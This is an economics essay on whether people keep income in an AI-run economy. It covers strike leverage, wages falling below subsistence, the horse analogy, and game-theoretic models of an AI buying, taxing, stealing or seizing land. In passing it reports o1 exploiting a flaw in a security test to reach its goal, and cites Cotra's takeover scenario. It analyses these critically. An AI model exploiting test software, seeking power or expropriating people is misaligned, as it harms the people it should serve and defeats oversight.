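If an AI economy can't run without a certain group of people, the group can threaten to stop it. How much they can demand depends on how long the economy can hold out. Let *v* be the output lost per day once production stops, *R* the number of days it would take to replace the workers, and *S* the number of days that stockpiles would last. If *R* is greater than *S*, a strike can cost the owners up to

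*v* × (*R* − *S*),

and otherwise it costs them almost nothing.

Suppose 5,000 people maintain an economy that produces $1 billion a day. Robots to replace them would take 100 days to build, and spare parts would last 60 days. If the workers all quit, the owners could lose 40 days of output, worth $40 billion, or $8 million per worker. Storing another 40 days of parts would remove that threat. The owners would gladly pay for the storage, so the workers' bargaining power would probably shrink before anyone used it.

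Some workers could stop the economy much sooner than others. Data centres fail almost at once without electricity, unless batteries or generators keep them running for a while, so power workers would have immediate leverage. A strike by chip-makers would take longer to have an effect, because existing chips would keep running. The table assumes that every chip lasts exactly six years. The right-hand column also assumes that capacity had been growing 2.6-fold a year before the strike, as AI computing capacity has recently, so most chips were new when the strike began.

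| Years after chip-making stops | Capacity left, if chips were evenly spread in age | Capacity left, if capacity had been growing 2.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 99% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 62% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

A strike by chip-makers would immediately stop computing capacity from growing but would hardly reduce it for several years. The AI could use those years to learn the chip-makers' jobs. If Lee is right that learning those jobs could take decades, the chip-makers could still win, provided they could live without wages for five years.

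Workers can be indispensable as a group even when each one is easy to replace. If anyone can do the work by following instructions through an earpiece, and a few thousand jobs attract millions of applicants, competition will hold wages down as in any other unskilled job. To bargain for more, the workers would need a union that newcomers couldn't undercut, a legal monopoly, or knowledge that the AI hadn't yet recorded. Toyota's craftsmen have such knowledge now, but they lose some of their advantage each time they teach it to a robot.

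A small workforce would find it easier to organise, but it would also be cheaper to buy off. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost the economy in the example five days' output. The last workers might become rich without any benefit to the billions whose work nobody needed. Cotra argues that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few who cooperate willingly or under coercion could be enough for it to take over.

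## Pay below the cost of living, and competition for land and energy

People whose work an AI economy doesn't need can still offer to work for less. If dealing with them cost nothing, some wage would make them worth hiring, but it might not buy enough food. The inspector in the earlier example needed $1 an hour to live on, and could gain from trade at 7 cents an hour but still starve.

People already go hungry in a world with trade, even though everyone has a comparative advantage in something. In a comment on an earlier post by Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the newsletter Maximum Progress, a reader points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and about a billion can't afford a healthy diet.

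### What happened to horses

American farms had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, although the human population had nearly doubled. Little in the earlier record pointed to this decline. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses per person in England, and later in the United States, held steady or rose over the 600 years before 1900, and people who predicted the horse's demise were repeatedly wrong. Farming, transport and war still depended on horses in 1910, after decades of rapid technological progress. In 1966, according to the same post, the economist Wassily Leontief used the horse's decline to warn of what might happen to workers.

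Economists often argue that people who lost their jobs to machines have always found work in new industries. An essay published by the World Economic Forum (2015) observes that someone could have said the same of horses a century ago, with oats and grooming in place of wages. That record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people will keep finding work, because horses also adapted to new machines for centuries before machines replaced them.

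A horse's work didn't have to become worthless for this to happen, only to earn less than the horse's keep.

### Why people might fare better than horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect a different outcome for people than for horses: AI is an imperfect substitute for people, people can use better tools, and people own the machines.

Tabarrok defines a perfect substitute as one that replaces people at the same rate in every task. An AI that did the work of ten programmers would also do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. He thinks engines were close to a perfect substitute for horses, because they were about 100 times better at everything. AI might instead do the work of 1,000 programmers but only two economists. A person who does economics then frees AI for programming, so people produce more when there is more AI. Tabarrok concedes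 that their wages could still fall if AI made the things they produce cheap enough.

Readers of the LessWrong copy, *What about the horses*, answered that engines weren't perfect substitutes for horses either. Horses find their own food, heal, reproduce and steer themselves, but engines still replaced them. By Tabarrok's own numbers, an AI copy that costs $2 an hour and does the work of two economists or 1,000 programmers replaces an hour of an economist's time for $1 and an hour of a programmer's time for a fifth of a cent. A programmer who switched to economics could earn 500 times as much, but that would still be only $1 an hour.

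The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* objects that the horse analogy depends almost entirely on the phrase "perfect substitute". The objection has some merit. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can swap one kind of labour for another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers. If it were 2 between people and AI, pay would keep rising as AI increased. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives a formula with this elasticity in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. If AI and people start out contributing equally, a hundredfold increase in AI raises wages 5.5-fold, and another hundredfold increase raises them a further ninefold.

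But in that formula, each time the amount of AI grows a hundredfold, replacing one more person also takes ten times as much AI. The formula doesn't describe a superintelligence that can do each job with a fixed amount of compute, even if that amount varies from job to job. In that case, pay levels off once AI does every job, as it did for Restrepo's site workers.

Tabarrok's second reason is that people can use better tools. Farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because machines let each farmer produce far more, and a horse can't drive a tractor. But an AI can drive one. Suppose a tractor rents for $50 an hour and an AI driver for $5, and the AI ploughs ten fields an hour. Competition brings the price of ploughing down to $5.50 a field. A person who ploughs six fields an hour with the same tractor takes in $33, which is less than the tractor's rent. Better tools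 raise people's pay as long as the tools need people to use them. One reader notes that horses also did well for a time, in the early railway age, when trains made their labour more productive.

In his earlier post, Tabarrok pointed to the past few centuries, when population growth and better transport brought most workers into competition with huge numbers of cleverer people. The workers' incomes still rose, which is good evidence that more competition needn't lower pay. But those competitors also had to eat, so none could work indefinitely for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

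The third reason is that horses owned nothing, whereas people own the AI and will spend some of the profits on things that people make. This seems the strongest of the three differences, but it mainly protects owners. Someone with no shares depends on what the owners like to buy, and whole countries may be in that position. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and guessed that Nigeria owns little of Anthropic or of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix. Tabarrok himself worries that AI-made status goods in virtual worlds could absorb the spending he expects to go to people. He also worries that fairly expensive robots of roughly human intelligence might take many jobs without making society much richer.

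### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett set out the case for wages below subsistence in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. By AGI he means technology that can replace people in all work, physical work included. He uses a standard formula for an economy's output,

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ,

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and each is that input's share of income. AI workers count as labour, so starting more of them increases *L*.

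In the short run, AI workers might multiply faster than the capital they work with. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. If labour receives 60% of income and nothing else changes, a tenfold increase in workers would lower wages by 60%.

AI could also build factories faster and speed up research. Barnett thinks wages might well rise for years as a result, much as they did after the Industrial Revolution, when technology began to improve faster than the population grew. He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more workers have to share the same land, as they did for most of history.

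When wages fell below subsistence in the past, people died, labour became scarcer, and wages recovered. If AI can replace workers, their deaths no longer make labour scarce, and wages can fall to the cost of running an AI. A reader of *What about the horses* asks what would happen if an AI ran on 10 watts, when a human body needs 100. Competition could then push the pay for a job down until it bought only a tenth of the energy a human body uses.

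Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He says these are guesses, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer people, and lingering distrust of AI in management and government. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because he thinks people could live on investments, public support or charity, though he doesn't rule out that they could lose their wealth to expropriation or violent revolution.

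Mass poverty can coexist with enormous output because the owners of capital can be the customers. Some critics find this combination incoherent, since firms need customers, but Imas told Patel that the economy would shrink for lack of demand only if rich owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also stopped investing. An owner who spends his profits on more data centres keeps factories busy whether or not anyone else can afford food.

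### Why Restrepo's wages hold up and Barnett's can fall

Wages don't fall in Restrepo's model because only compute and labour are scarce, so a growing machine workforce doesn't compete with people for land. Barnett's formula includes land, which is in fixed supply. If labour and capital both grow *n*-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls to *n*⁻ᶜ times its original level, where *c* is land's share of income.

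| Growth of labour and capital | Wage with no fixed resource | Wage if fixed resources receive 10% of income | Wage if they receive 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 100% | 79% | 32% |
| 1,000-fold | 100% | 50% | 3% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100% | 25% | 0.1% |

Trammell reaches the same conclusion in more general terms. If technology improves evenly, wages reliably fall only when AI is a close enough substitute for people and something in fixed supply limits the whole economy. He thinks people who expect cheap robots to lower everyone's pay usually leave out the second condition. A robot may do a person's job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, but that kilowatt-hour could be worth a great deal if it produces a lot. Barnett replied in the comments that these were almost exactly his own conditions, and that he considers them fairly plausible in the long run.

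Trammell adds that natural resources account for a small share of income today, so the effect should be weak at first. In the table, with a 10% share, labour and capital would have to grow about 600 trillion-fold before a wage of $30 an hour fell to $1, although a wage of $2 would fall to $1 after 1,000-fold growth. Barnett's odds for the next 20 years therefore depend much more on a shortage of factories and roads than on a shortage of land.

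The table measures pay in goods of every kind, but food needs land. In Barnett's formula, labour and land each receive a fixed share of income. If the workforce grows 1,000-fold, each worker can therefore rent only a thousandth as much land as before, even if technology improves. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year and a hectare of farmland rents for $400 a year, so his pay would rent 100 hectares. Growing one person's grain takes about 530 square metres. After a 1,900-fold increase in the workforce, his whole wage would rent just enough land to grow his own grain. Someone who earns $2,000 a year would reach that point after a 94-fold increase. Higher crop yields or food grown without farmland would postpone it.

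Wages can also fall when no resource is in fixed supply. Trammell imagines an economy in which capital can either work alone or serve as tools for people. If capital working alone becomes more productive, owners shift capital away from tools. Suppose tools and labour each receive half the income from their joint work. If capital working alone then becomes ten times as productive, people are left with a hundredth of the tools and a tenth of the pay. Unlike Restrepo's workers, they couldn't move to a place without AI and produce what they did before, because they would have to pay as much for their tools as a factory without people would. Their wages rise instead if their tools improve as fast as the machines that work alone.

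Trammell also disputes how far wages fall in Korinek and Suh's model. The wage it predicts after full automation depends on which parameters they hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes for people, and Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that nothing in particular justifies their choice. On this view, we can't work out from theory alone where wages would settle, even if land weren't scarce.

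### The sunlight that reaches Earth

Yudkowsky considers an extreme case of competition for resources, in which a superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and the superintelligence could leave a gap that size for us. Some people infer that it would, because it would lose so little energy. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and that Arnault doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks. Similarly, the small size of the loss wouldn't give an AI that doesn't value people a reason to accept it.

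To buy the sunlight with their work, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts, or 21 megawatts for each of 8 billion people. Panels that turned a fifth of that into electricity could power about 6,000 H100 chips per person. Even if the AI left only enough light to grow everyone's grain, each person would have to be worth more to it than the 30 chips that light could power. Yudkowsky adds that even a valuable product won't sell if the buyer can get it more cheaply elsewhere, and a superintelligence could presumably make most things for itself.

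The argument assumes that at least one AI would want all that sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems, because a system that is satisfied with a small solar panel earns them nothing. His example is OpenAI's o1 model, which was supposed to break into a computer and steal a secret in a security test. The computer had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test software, started the computer itself and made it print the secret. This is evidence that training on hard problems makes a system persist at an assigned task, but it is weak evidence that a system would go on to want the output of a star. Still, one system that did want it could be enough for the argument to hold, unless the others stopped it.

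Competition for energy could start long before anyone encloses the Sun. Smith's conclusion depends on a limit that applies only to AI, and he accepts that if owners could turn any amount of energy into compute, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He thinks milder versions have already happened. Farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water and sometimes leave nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, richer customers far away outbid local people.

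Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, and when he republished the essay he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. He and Barnett both think that comparative advantage can't protect people if AI competes with them for what they need to live, but they disagree, mainly about whether AI will do so.

### What people could sell besides labour

Land becomes more valuable in the same scenario that lowers wages. In Barnett's formula, if land receives 10% of income, and labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold, the wage halves but rents rise about 500-fold. Divided equally, the world's land, including deserts and ice, would come to 1.9 hectares per person, or 35 times the area needed to grow one person's grain. People could feed themselves on a small part of their share and live very well on the rent from the rest.

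Most people own no farmland, though, and some own no land at all. In the interview, Patel and Trammell note that an ordinary family's wealth is mostly its home, which is valuable because it is near other people. AI firms might not value that location, but they might value the sunlight. A 500-square-metre plot could produce 20 kilowatts of solar power on average, worth about $17,500 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before the cost of the panels. Nobody pays that much to rent such a plot for its sunlight today because sunny land is plentiful. If such land became scarce enough to make food expensive, a suburban garden would be worth a lot too.

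Minerals are a less dependable source of income than land. An AI that needed zinc would pay no more than it would cost to recycle old zinc, use another metal or mine elsewhere. An owner can also sell each tonne only once, whereas a landowner can collect rent every year.

A community could charge AI firms for legal permission, such as a permit to build a power plant. A firm would pay up to the extra cost of using the next-best site, so the permit would be worth little if a neighbouring country gave permits away. Laws that reserve certain jobs for people work in much the same way, because a firm that hires those people is paying for the right to operate as much as for their work. Trammell thinks rules requiring judges, jurors and licensed professionals to be human will be temporary, since societies run by more efficient AI systems would probably outcompete the rest. That prediction is speculative,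 but permission is valuable only while someone can stop firms from operating without it.

Goods and services that buyers value because a human provides them are the most promising thing for people to sell. Imas calls this the relational sector, and it includes more than performers such as ballerinas. A doctor whose paperwork and diagnoses were automated would belong to it if patients paid extra to hear their diagnosis from a person. This demand would distinguish human workers from horses, because nobody who wanted a parcel delivered cared whether a horse had pulled the cart.

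Imas and his colleagues tested the idea by having people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people bid much more for it if a person had made it than if an AI had. When they learned there would be 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print, while their bids for the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks they were paying for a connection with the artist. If so, the premium may be hard to earn on a large scale, because it shrinks as the artist sells more copies. Imas says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs would command such a premium.

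Trammell expects the sector to stay small. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who predicts that people will one day have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want and will spend the rest of their money on singers. People did get richer, but they also invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The richest people's spending may matter most. People who always want more capital save more than people who are satisfied with what they have, so they end up with most of the wealth and spend little of it on human services.

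Another problem, according to Patel, is that people who sell services to each other also buy things from machines, but machines don't buy coffee from a human barista. At present, much of what people spend on goods comes back to workers as pay. Trammell says that across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics, about half of what customers pay goes to workers and the rest to capital. In a fully automated chain, workers would receive none of it.

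Suppose people receive $100 in dividends and rent from the machine economy and spend half of all their income on each other's services. Those services bring in another $100, raising total income to $200, and the other half of their spending goes back to the machine economy. If they spent nine-tenths on each other, services would bring in $900. But without dividends or rent, no money would come in from the machine economy, whatever share they spent on each other. Human-made goods can spread income from the machine economy widely, but unless AIs buy them too, people need something else to sell or own before they can buy anything from the machine economy.

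### A separate human economy

People could still trade with one another if the AI economy wanted nothing from them. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that the human and AI economies would separate. In each round of their model, every agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on other agents' products. Its long-run benefit is the money it ends up with multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar.

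This has an odd result when there are two agents, A and B, and B spends all its money with A. A ends up with all the money if it buys only from itself, but with half if it buys everything from B. A should therefore buy from B only if B's products give it at least twice as much per dollar as its own. Real buyers don't behave like this. Trammell notes that similar countries trade with each other even though opening trade raises their output only slightly.

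Cai and colleagues' result about superintelligence involves two powerful AI agents and two people. They assume that either AI gives any buyer more per dollar than either person does. The AIs then have no reason to buy from people, so money that people spend on AI never comes back to them. Someone who spent 10% of their money on AI each round would have about half a percent left after 50 rounds. In equilibrium, people therefore buy nothing from the AIs, so the AIs add nothing to their welfare. Cai and colleagues write in the abstract that this happens in "some equilibria", but their theorem covers every equilibrium of the four-agent case.

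Several assumptions produce this result:

- The total amount of money never changes, and agents never change how they divide their spending, so people can't cut back when their money runs low.
- Only the long-run average counts. A medicine that saves someone's life today is worth nothing if buying it leaves him penniless in the end.
- The model has no distinct products and no prices that adjust. If people charged little enough, a dollar would buy more from them than from an AI, and the AI would have a reason to hire them. Comparative advantage works through that fall in price.
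- People own no part of the AI and receive no taxes from it, so no money comes back to them that way either.

Cai and colleagues intend to add distinct products, short-term benefits and a growing money supply in later work. Until then, their theorem provides little evidence about whether trade would stop, but it correctly describes what happens to people who keep buying from a seller that never buys from them.

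In a separate economy, eight billion people with today's knowledge could go on producing what they produce today only if they kept today's resources. Farms and pasture cover about a third of the world's land, and people use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. With 1% of the world's land and average yields, they could grow grain for about 2.8 billion people. They would also have to maintain their own factories and skills, which might be difficult after a few decades of buying everything from machines.

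People might give up the land voluntarily. Suppose a farmer earns $400 a year from a hectare of wheat and an AI firm offers $4,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The farmer accepts and can afford bread at almost any price. His landless neighbours now have less wheat to buy and nothing to sell that the firm wants. Each such deal makes both parties richer, but enough of them would leave the human economy without farms. To prevent this, people would need a law that reserved enough land and energy for human use or shared out the rent, and the power to enforce it against the AI firms.

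## Trading, taking or leaving alone

A law that reserves land for people offers little protection if nobody can enforce it against an AI. Comparative advantage doesn't provide that protection either, because the theorem compares trade only with isolation, and the stronger party might do better still by taking what the other has.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates the difference with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person swaps one cat video for two hamburgers, he gets the hamburgers for half the energy, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spent on one.

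Suppose the person can make 100 videos a day. A day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 more videos, while a day's supply of the person's energy would be enough for 50,000. If a failed theft cost the AI the day's trade and nothing else, it would gain on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above one in 1,000. (The essay says one in 50,000, which doesn't seem to follow from its own figures.)

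The essay gives some reasons why countries seldom behave like this. Much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild, and the war would damage the invader too. But an AI with its own robots might want only the land and energy.

### Thompson's four games

Thompson, the economist who imagines an AI that wants zinc people own, thinks that even an AI with no concern for people would usually not take everything. The Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) welcomed the first version of his argument as a contribution to a literature, not the final word. His June 2026 revision sets out four games between an AI and humanity.

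In the first game, people can punish theft. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by limiting its electricity or compute. The AI gains most from unpunished theft, gains less from buying, and loses if people punish it. It therefore buys if it expects punishment, which it should expect only if punishing it costs people less than putting up with the theft. Suppose the theft would cost people $10 million. If punishing the AI would cost them $4 million, the AI buys. If punishing it would cost them $15 million, the AI steals and people let it.

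In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other territories and people can move. Each period, the local AI buys, steals everything, or "skims", which means taking little enough that people stay. People then decide whether to stay, resist or leave. If it ever steals everything, they leave for good. Let *G* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, *D* what it gets in each later period after people leave, and *M* what it gets in each period by skimming. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what one unit of zinc in the next period is worth to the AI today. Skimming is the better choice if

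δ × (*G* − *D*) ≥ *G* − *M*.

If *G* is 100, *M* is 40 and *D* is 10, the AI skims if δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, skimming forever is worth 400 to it, while stealing everything is worth 190. Thompson assumes that buying is worth less to the AI than any kind of taking, so the AI never trades in this game, and people get only the part of their output that they keep.

In the third game, there is only one AI and people cannot leave. Only the AI makes a choice, and it can buy, tax or steal everything. If it steals everything, people produce less afterwards because they expect the AI to steal from them again. The formula is the same, with *M* as the tax and *D* as what the AI can take from discouraged people. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so he expects it to tax. He warns that designing AIs to be short-sighted could make a powerful one more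 destructive, although some researchers hope it would make AIs less inclined to seek power. An AI might also commit itself to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more.

Thompson accepts that the third game also describes slavery. A patient owner would feed and educate the people it owned, and treat their illnesses, if that raised their output. So the outcomes he describes as avoiding catastrophe include some that most people would call catastrophic.

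In the fourth game, the AI can deal with people only once and has no stake in their future. People first decide whether to produce a surplus of zinc or only enough for themselves. The AI then steals from them, buys from them or ignores them. If there is no surplus, the AI has to pay in advance to buy, and people then decide whether to deliver. The payoffs below are invented but follow Thompson's ranking, with δ at 0.9.

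| People produce | What happens next | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surplus | AI steals it | 100 | −40 |
| A surplus | AI buys it | 60 | 50 |
| A surplus | AI ignores them | 40 | 30 |
| Enough for themselves | AI steals what they have | 10 | −5 |
| Enough for themselves | AI ignores them | 40 | 10 |
| Enough for themselves | AI pays in advance, people deliver | 54 | 50 |
| Enough for themselves | AI pays in advance, people don't deliver | 9 | 45.5 |

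We can solve the game by working backward. People who have received the advance get 50 if they deliver and 45.5 if they don't, because the AI would come back and take what little they have. So they deliver. The AI expects this and pays in advance, since 54 is more than the 40 it gets by ignoring them. The AI would have stolen any surplus people had produced, so they hold back, receive the advance and end up with 50. The AI pays if δ is at least 40/60, or two-thirds. A less patient AI ignores them, and they get 10.

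The weak point is the promise to deliver. In Thompson's payoffs, the advance is worth the same to people whether or not they do the work. If mining the zinc took 8 units' worth of effort, people would save 8 by breaking their promise and lose only 4.5. They would stop working, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay the advance.

Thompson writes that people fare worse in each game than in the one before, but his payoffs don't support this for the last step, from taxation to credit. Under taxation people lose something every period, while in the credit game they either get the full benefit of trade or live undisturbed on what they make for themselves.

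His main conclusion is that the worst outcome happens only when people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

### Goods that don't exist yet

Thompson adapted the credit game from a real case. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) studied caravans that travelled inland from the Angolan coast in the late nineteenth century for ivory, rubber and beeswax. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The traders were armed, supplied most of the few guns that reached the interior, and could escape to the coast, so robbing a village was often cheaper for them than trading with it.

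Villagers responded by leaving the rubber and wax in the forest until a trader had paid for them. They asked to be paid in cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which they used up before he could take them back. Traders sometimes waited years for delivery. Even so, by the end of the century Angola was exporting nearly $4 million worth of lawful goods a year from the remote interior.

Credit also gave a caravan a reason to keep its debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. An AI that had paid people in advance would have a similar reason to protect them from other AIs.

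Credit protected villagers much less when traders wanted slaves or when a village's wealth was in livestock, because traders could seize people and animals on arrival. In Leeson's model, a trader who would gain 45 from plunder and 60 from trade pays in advance if his δ, the weight he gives to later gains, is above 0.75. If plunder would bring him 66, he won't pay in advance however patient he is. Villages with livestock also charged traders tribute before dealing with them. Patient traders paid it, which helped make up for what impatient ones stole.

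Land and ore are more like livestock, which can be seized, than like uncollected rubber, which people must first gather. People can refuse to mine zinc, but their refusal matters only if the AI needs their labor.

### Replacing a trading partner

Thompson defends this premise in a footnote, arguing that even if an AI were better than people at mining zinc, its processing power might be more valuable in interstellar engineering, so it would leave the mining to them. This is Smith's argument from opportunity cost, and it fails at the same crossover point, when replacing people takes fewer resources than supporting and dealing with them.

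| Game | What restrains the AI | When it can do better without people |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Punishment | Still works, if people can still punish it |
| Rival AIs | The output it would lose if people left | It loses nothing, and its rivals don't want them either |
| One ruler | The tax it would lose in future | It takes over the land and uses its own machines |
| Credit | The goods that people have yet to make | It doesn't pay, and either ignores them or takes their land |

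The sanctions game holds up best because it doesn't depend on human labour. People who own a zinc deposit can still sell it after their work has become worthless, as long as a government can still punish theft. Punishing theft could become harder if AI also ran the power stations and the police.

In the two games with the formula, the AI's later income, *D*, might be 50 instead of 10 if it can put robots on the land it seizes. The formula then requires a δ of at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. Once *D* is as large as *M*, no amount of patience makes the AI stop at skimming or taxing.

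An AI's patience can then work against people. Suppose an AI collects 40 a year in tax, and could spend 500 once on machines that would bring in 80 a year from the same land. At a δ of 0.9, the tax is worth 400 and the machines are worth 300 after their cost, so the AI keeps the people. At a δ of 0.99, the tax is worth 4,000 and the machines 7,500, so the AI replaces them. Short-sightedness, Thompson's third condition for the worst outcome, is therefore no longer necessary once the AI has a better use for the land.

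The credit game ends similarly. With the payoffs above, the AI gets 60 from zinc that people deliver and 40 from ignoring them. If it can make or buy zinc elsewhere so cheaply that ignoring them is worth 70, it won't pay in advance. This is Yudkowsky's point about buyers with a cheaper source. People who produce only for themselves might then be safe if they had nothing else worth taking. But if their land were worth 80 to the AI, it would take the land.

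Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He argues that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more eager they would be to find a way to pay. But they might not have enough to offer. If preventing the pollution would cost the AI $1 billion and people own only $100 million worth of things it wants, they can't make a deal even if their lives depend on it. And if nobody can punish the AI, it could take those things without a deal.

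### Ants and mosquitoes

People who expect a superintelligence to trade with us are often told that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would give in return, not because they are weak or have nothing to offer.

Ants could chase away other insects, clean the inside of pipes, find leaks, or carry glue to cracks people can't reach. We can't get most of these services by force, because all we can do is kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day and might work for $5 a day. She also estimates that a colony can strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, or 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than 50 grams, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.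 Even ants with no skills could offer to leave our kitchens in return for a plate of honey.

Grace thinks it is misleading to compare us to ants, because an AI could talk to us. But she doesn't think communication would be enough to keep trade going forever. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people do, so she suggests that AI might want to trade with ants for longer than with us.

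Critics reply that language wouldn't make ants useful. An ant sent to spy on a shipyard wouldn't know what a submarine was, and it couldn't follow an unfamiliar order or keep a promise. Grace partly anticipates this, saying that ants may lack the concepts and memory for a deal, but she thinks simple deals need very little of either. A more serious objection is that ants would be useful in her examples only because we can't build robots that small and reliable, whereas a superintelligence that needed something with human hands could build it.

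Trading with mosquitoes might be cheaper than exterminating them. We could offer them stored animal blood if they agreed never to bite anyone, and both sides would gain. Exterminating them would be very difficult and could damage ecosystems we depend on. On this view, the obstacle to trade is coordination, and even someone who cared nothing for mosquitoes would prefer to give them the blood. Better technology wouldn't necessarily change this, since it might reduce the cost of blood as quickly as the cost of extermination.

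The other side points out that extermination has to be paid for only once. Suppose the blood would cost $1 billion a year. At 5% interest, supplying it forever would cost as much as spending $20 billion today, so extermination would be cheaper at $15 billion but not at $30 billion. Neither result would change if technology cut both costs tenfold. Which option is cheaper depends on the ratio of the two costs, and we can't infer that ratio for people and AI from the mosquito example.

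People also take up land and energy that an AI could use, while mosquitoes take up very little that we want. The next table covers a community whose land an AI could seize for a one-off cost. At 5% interest, $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million today.

| AI's yearly gain from trade | Yearly value of the land to the AI | Cost of seizing it | Total gain from trade | Total gain from taking | AI's best choice |
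|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $2 million | $50 million | $20 million | −$10 million | Trade |
| Nothing | $2 million | $50 million | Nothing | −$10 million | Leave them alone |
| $1 million | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million | $35 million | Take |
| $1 million | $10 million | $50 million | $20 million | $150 million | Take |

Comparative advantage affects only the gain from trade. An AI could take a community's land even if it valued that community's work. It could also leave alone a community whose work it had no use for, because conquest would take more effort than it was worth. If AI becomes much better at fighting, or land becomes scarce enough, even a large gain from trade might not protect people.

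### Why an AI might not seek power

Taking things requires power, and an AI might have reasons not to acquire it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources ends up with everything there.

Gans then adds a cost to becoming stronger. The AI starts with no strength, robs the weakest people and spends some of the proceeds on becoming strong enough to rob the next weakest. It continues as long as each increase in strength brings in more than it costs. Suppose people own 100 units between them, spread evenly from weakest to strongest, and overpowering a fraction *y* of them costs 60*y*² units. The AI stops after robbing about 83% of people, because robbing the rest would cost more than they own. If the cost falls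 to 40*y*², it robs everyone. Gans assumes that people can't join forces, though doing so would presumably make them harder to rob.

Gans's argument for restraint assumes that an AI can improve itself only by starting other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it must start an AI whose goal is power. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would then face the same problem as its human makers. The new AI would be stronger, would have a different goal and could take all the first AI's resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore doesn't start one, though it does start AIs that do research, because they are too weak to take its resources.

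Gans considers two reasons an AI might not hold back from creating a stronger one. First, it might give the new AI the goal of handing over whatever it took. Gans doubts this would work, because the new AI could never be certain it had enough power and might keep accumulating it. Second, the AI might be able to improve itself while keeping its original goal. Gans accepts that it would then have no reason to hold back, and says he can't settle whether this is possible. If copies tend to drift towards different goals, as Hendrycks expects, a cautious AI has more reason for restraint. But people could also give an AI weapons and robots, and then it wouldn't need to create a stronger one.

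Gans concludes that an AI without power would have to get everything through voluntary trade, and so couldn't make people worse off. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because voluntary sales of farmland to AI firms could still make food too expensive for people without land.

### Trade and land in North America

European settlers and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale, so critics of the trade argument who say the two sides hardly traded are wrong. Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, as legal money, and settlers and governments also bought land. According to the Independent Institute, trade and cooperation were much more common than violence in the first half of the nineteenth century, and total payments for Native American land had reached some $800 million by the twentieth. That is roughly 40 cents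 an acre for the about 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous United States.

Early on, buying land from Native Americans often cost less than fighting them for it. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains explains that the colonising powers made treaties because they weren't strong enough to defeat the Native Americans. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, settlers pressed for land, and impoverished tribes rarely had any choice but to sell. Officials obtained many agreements by fraud or duress.

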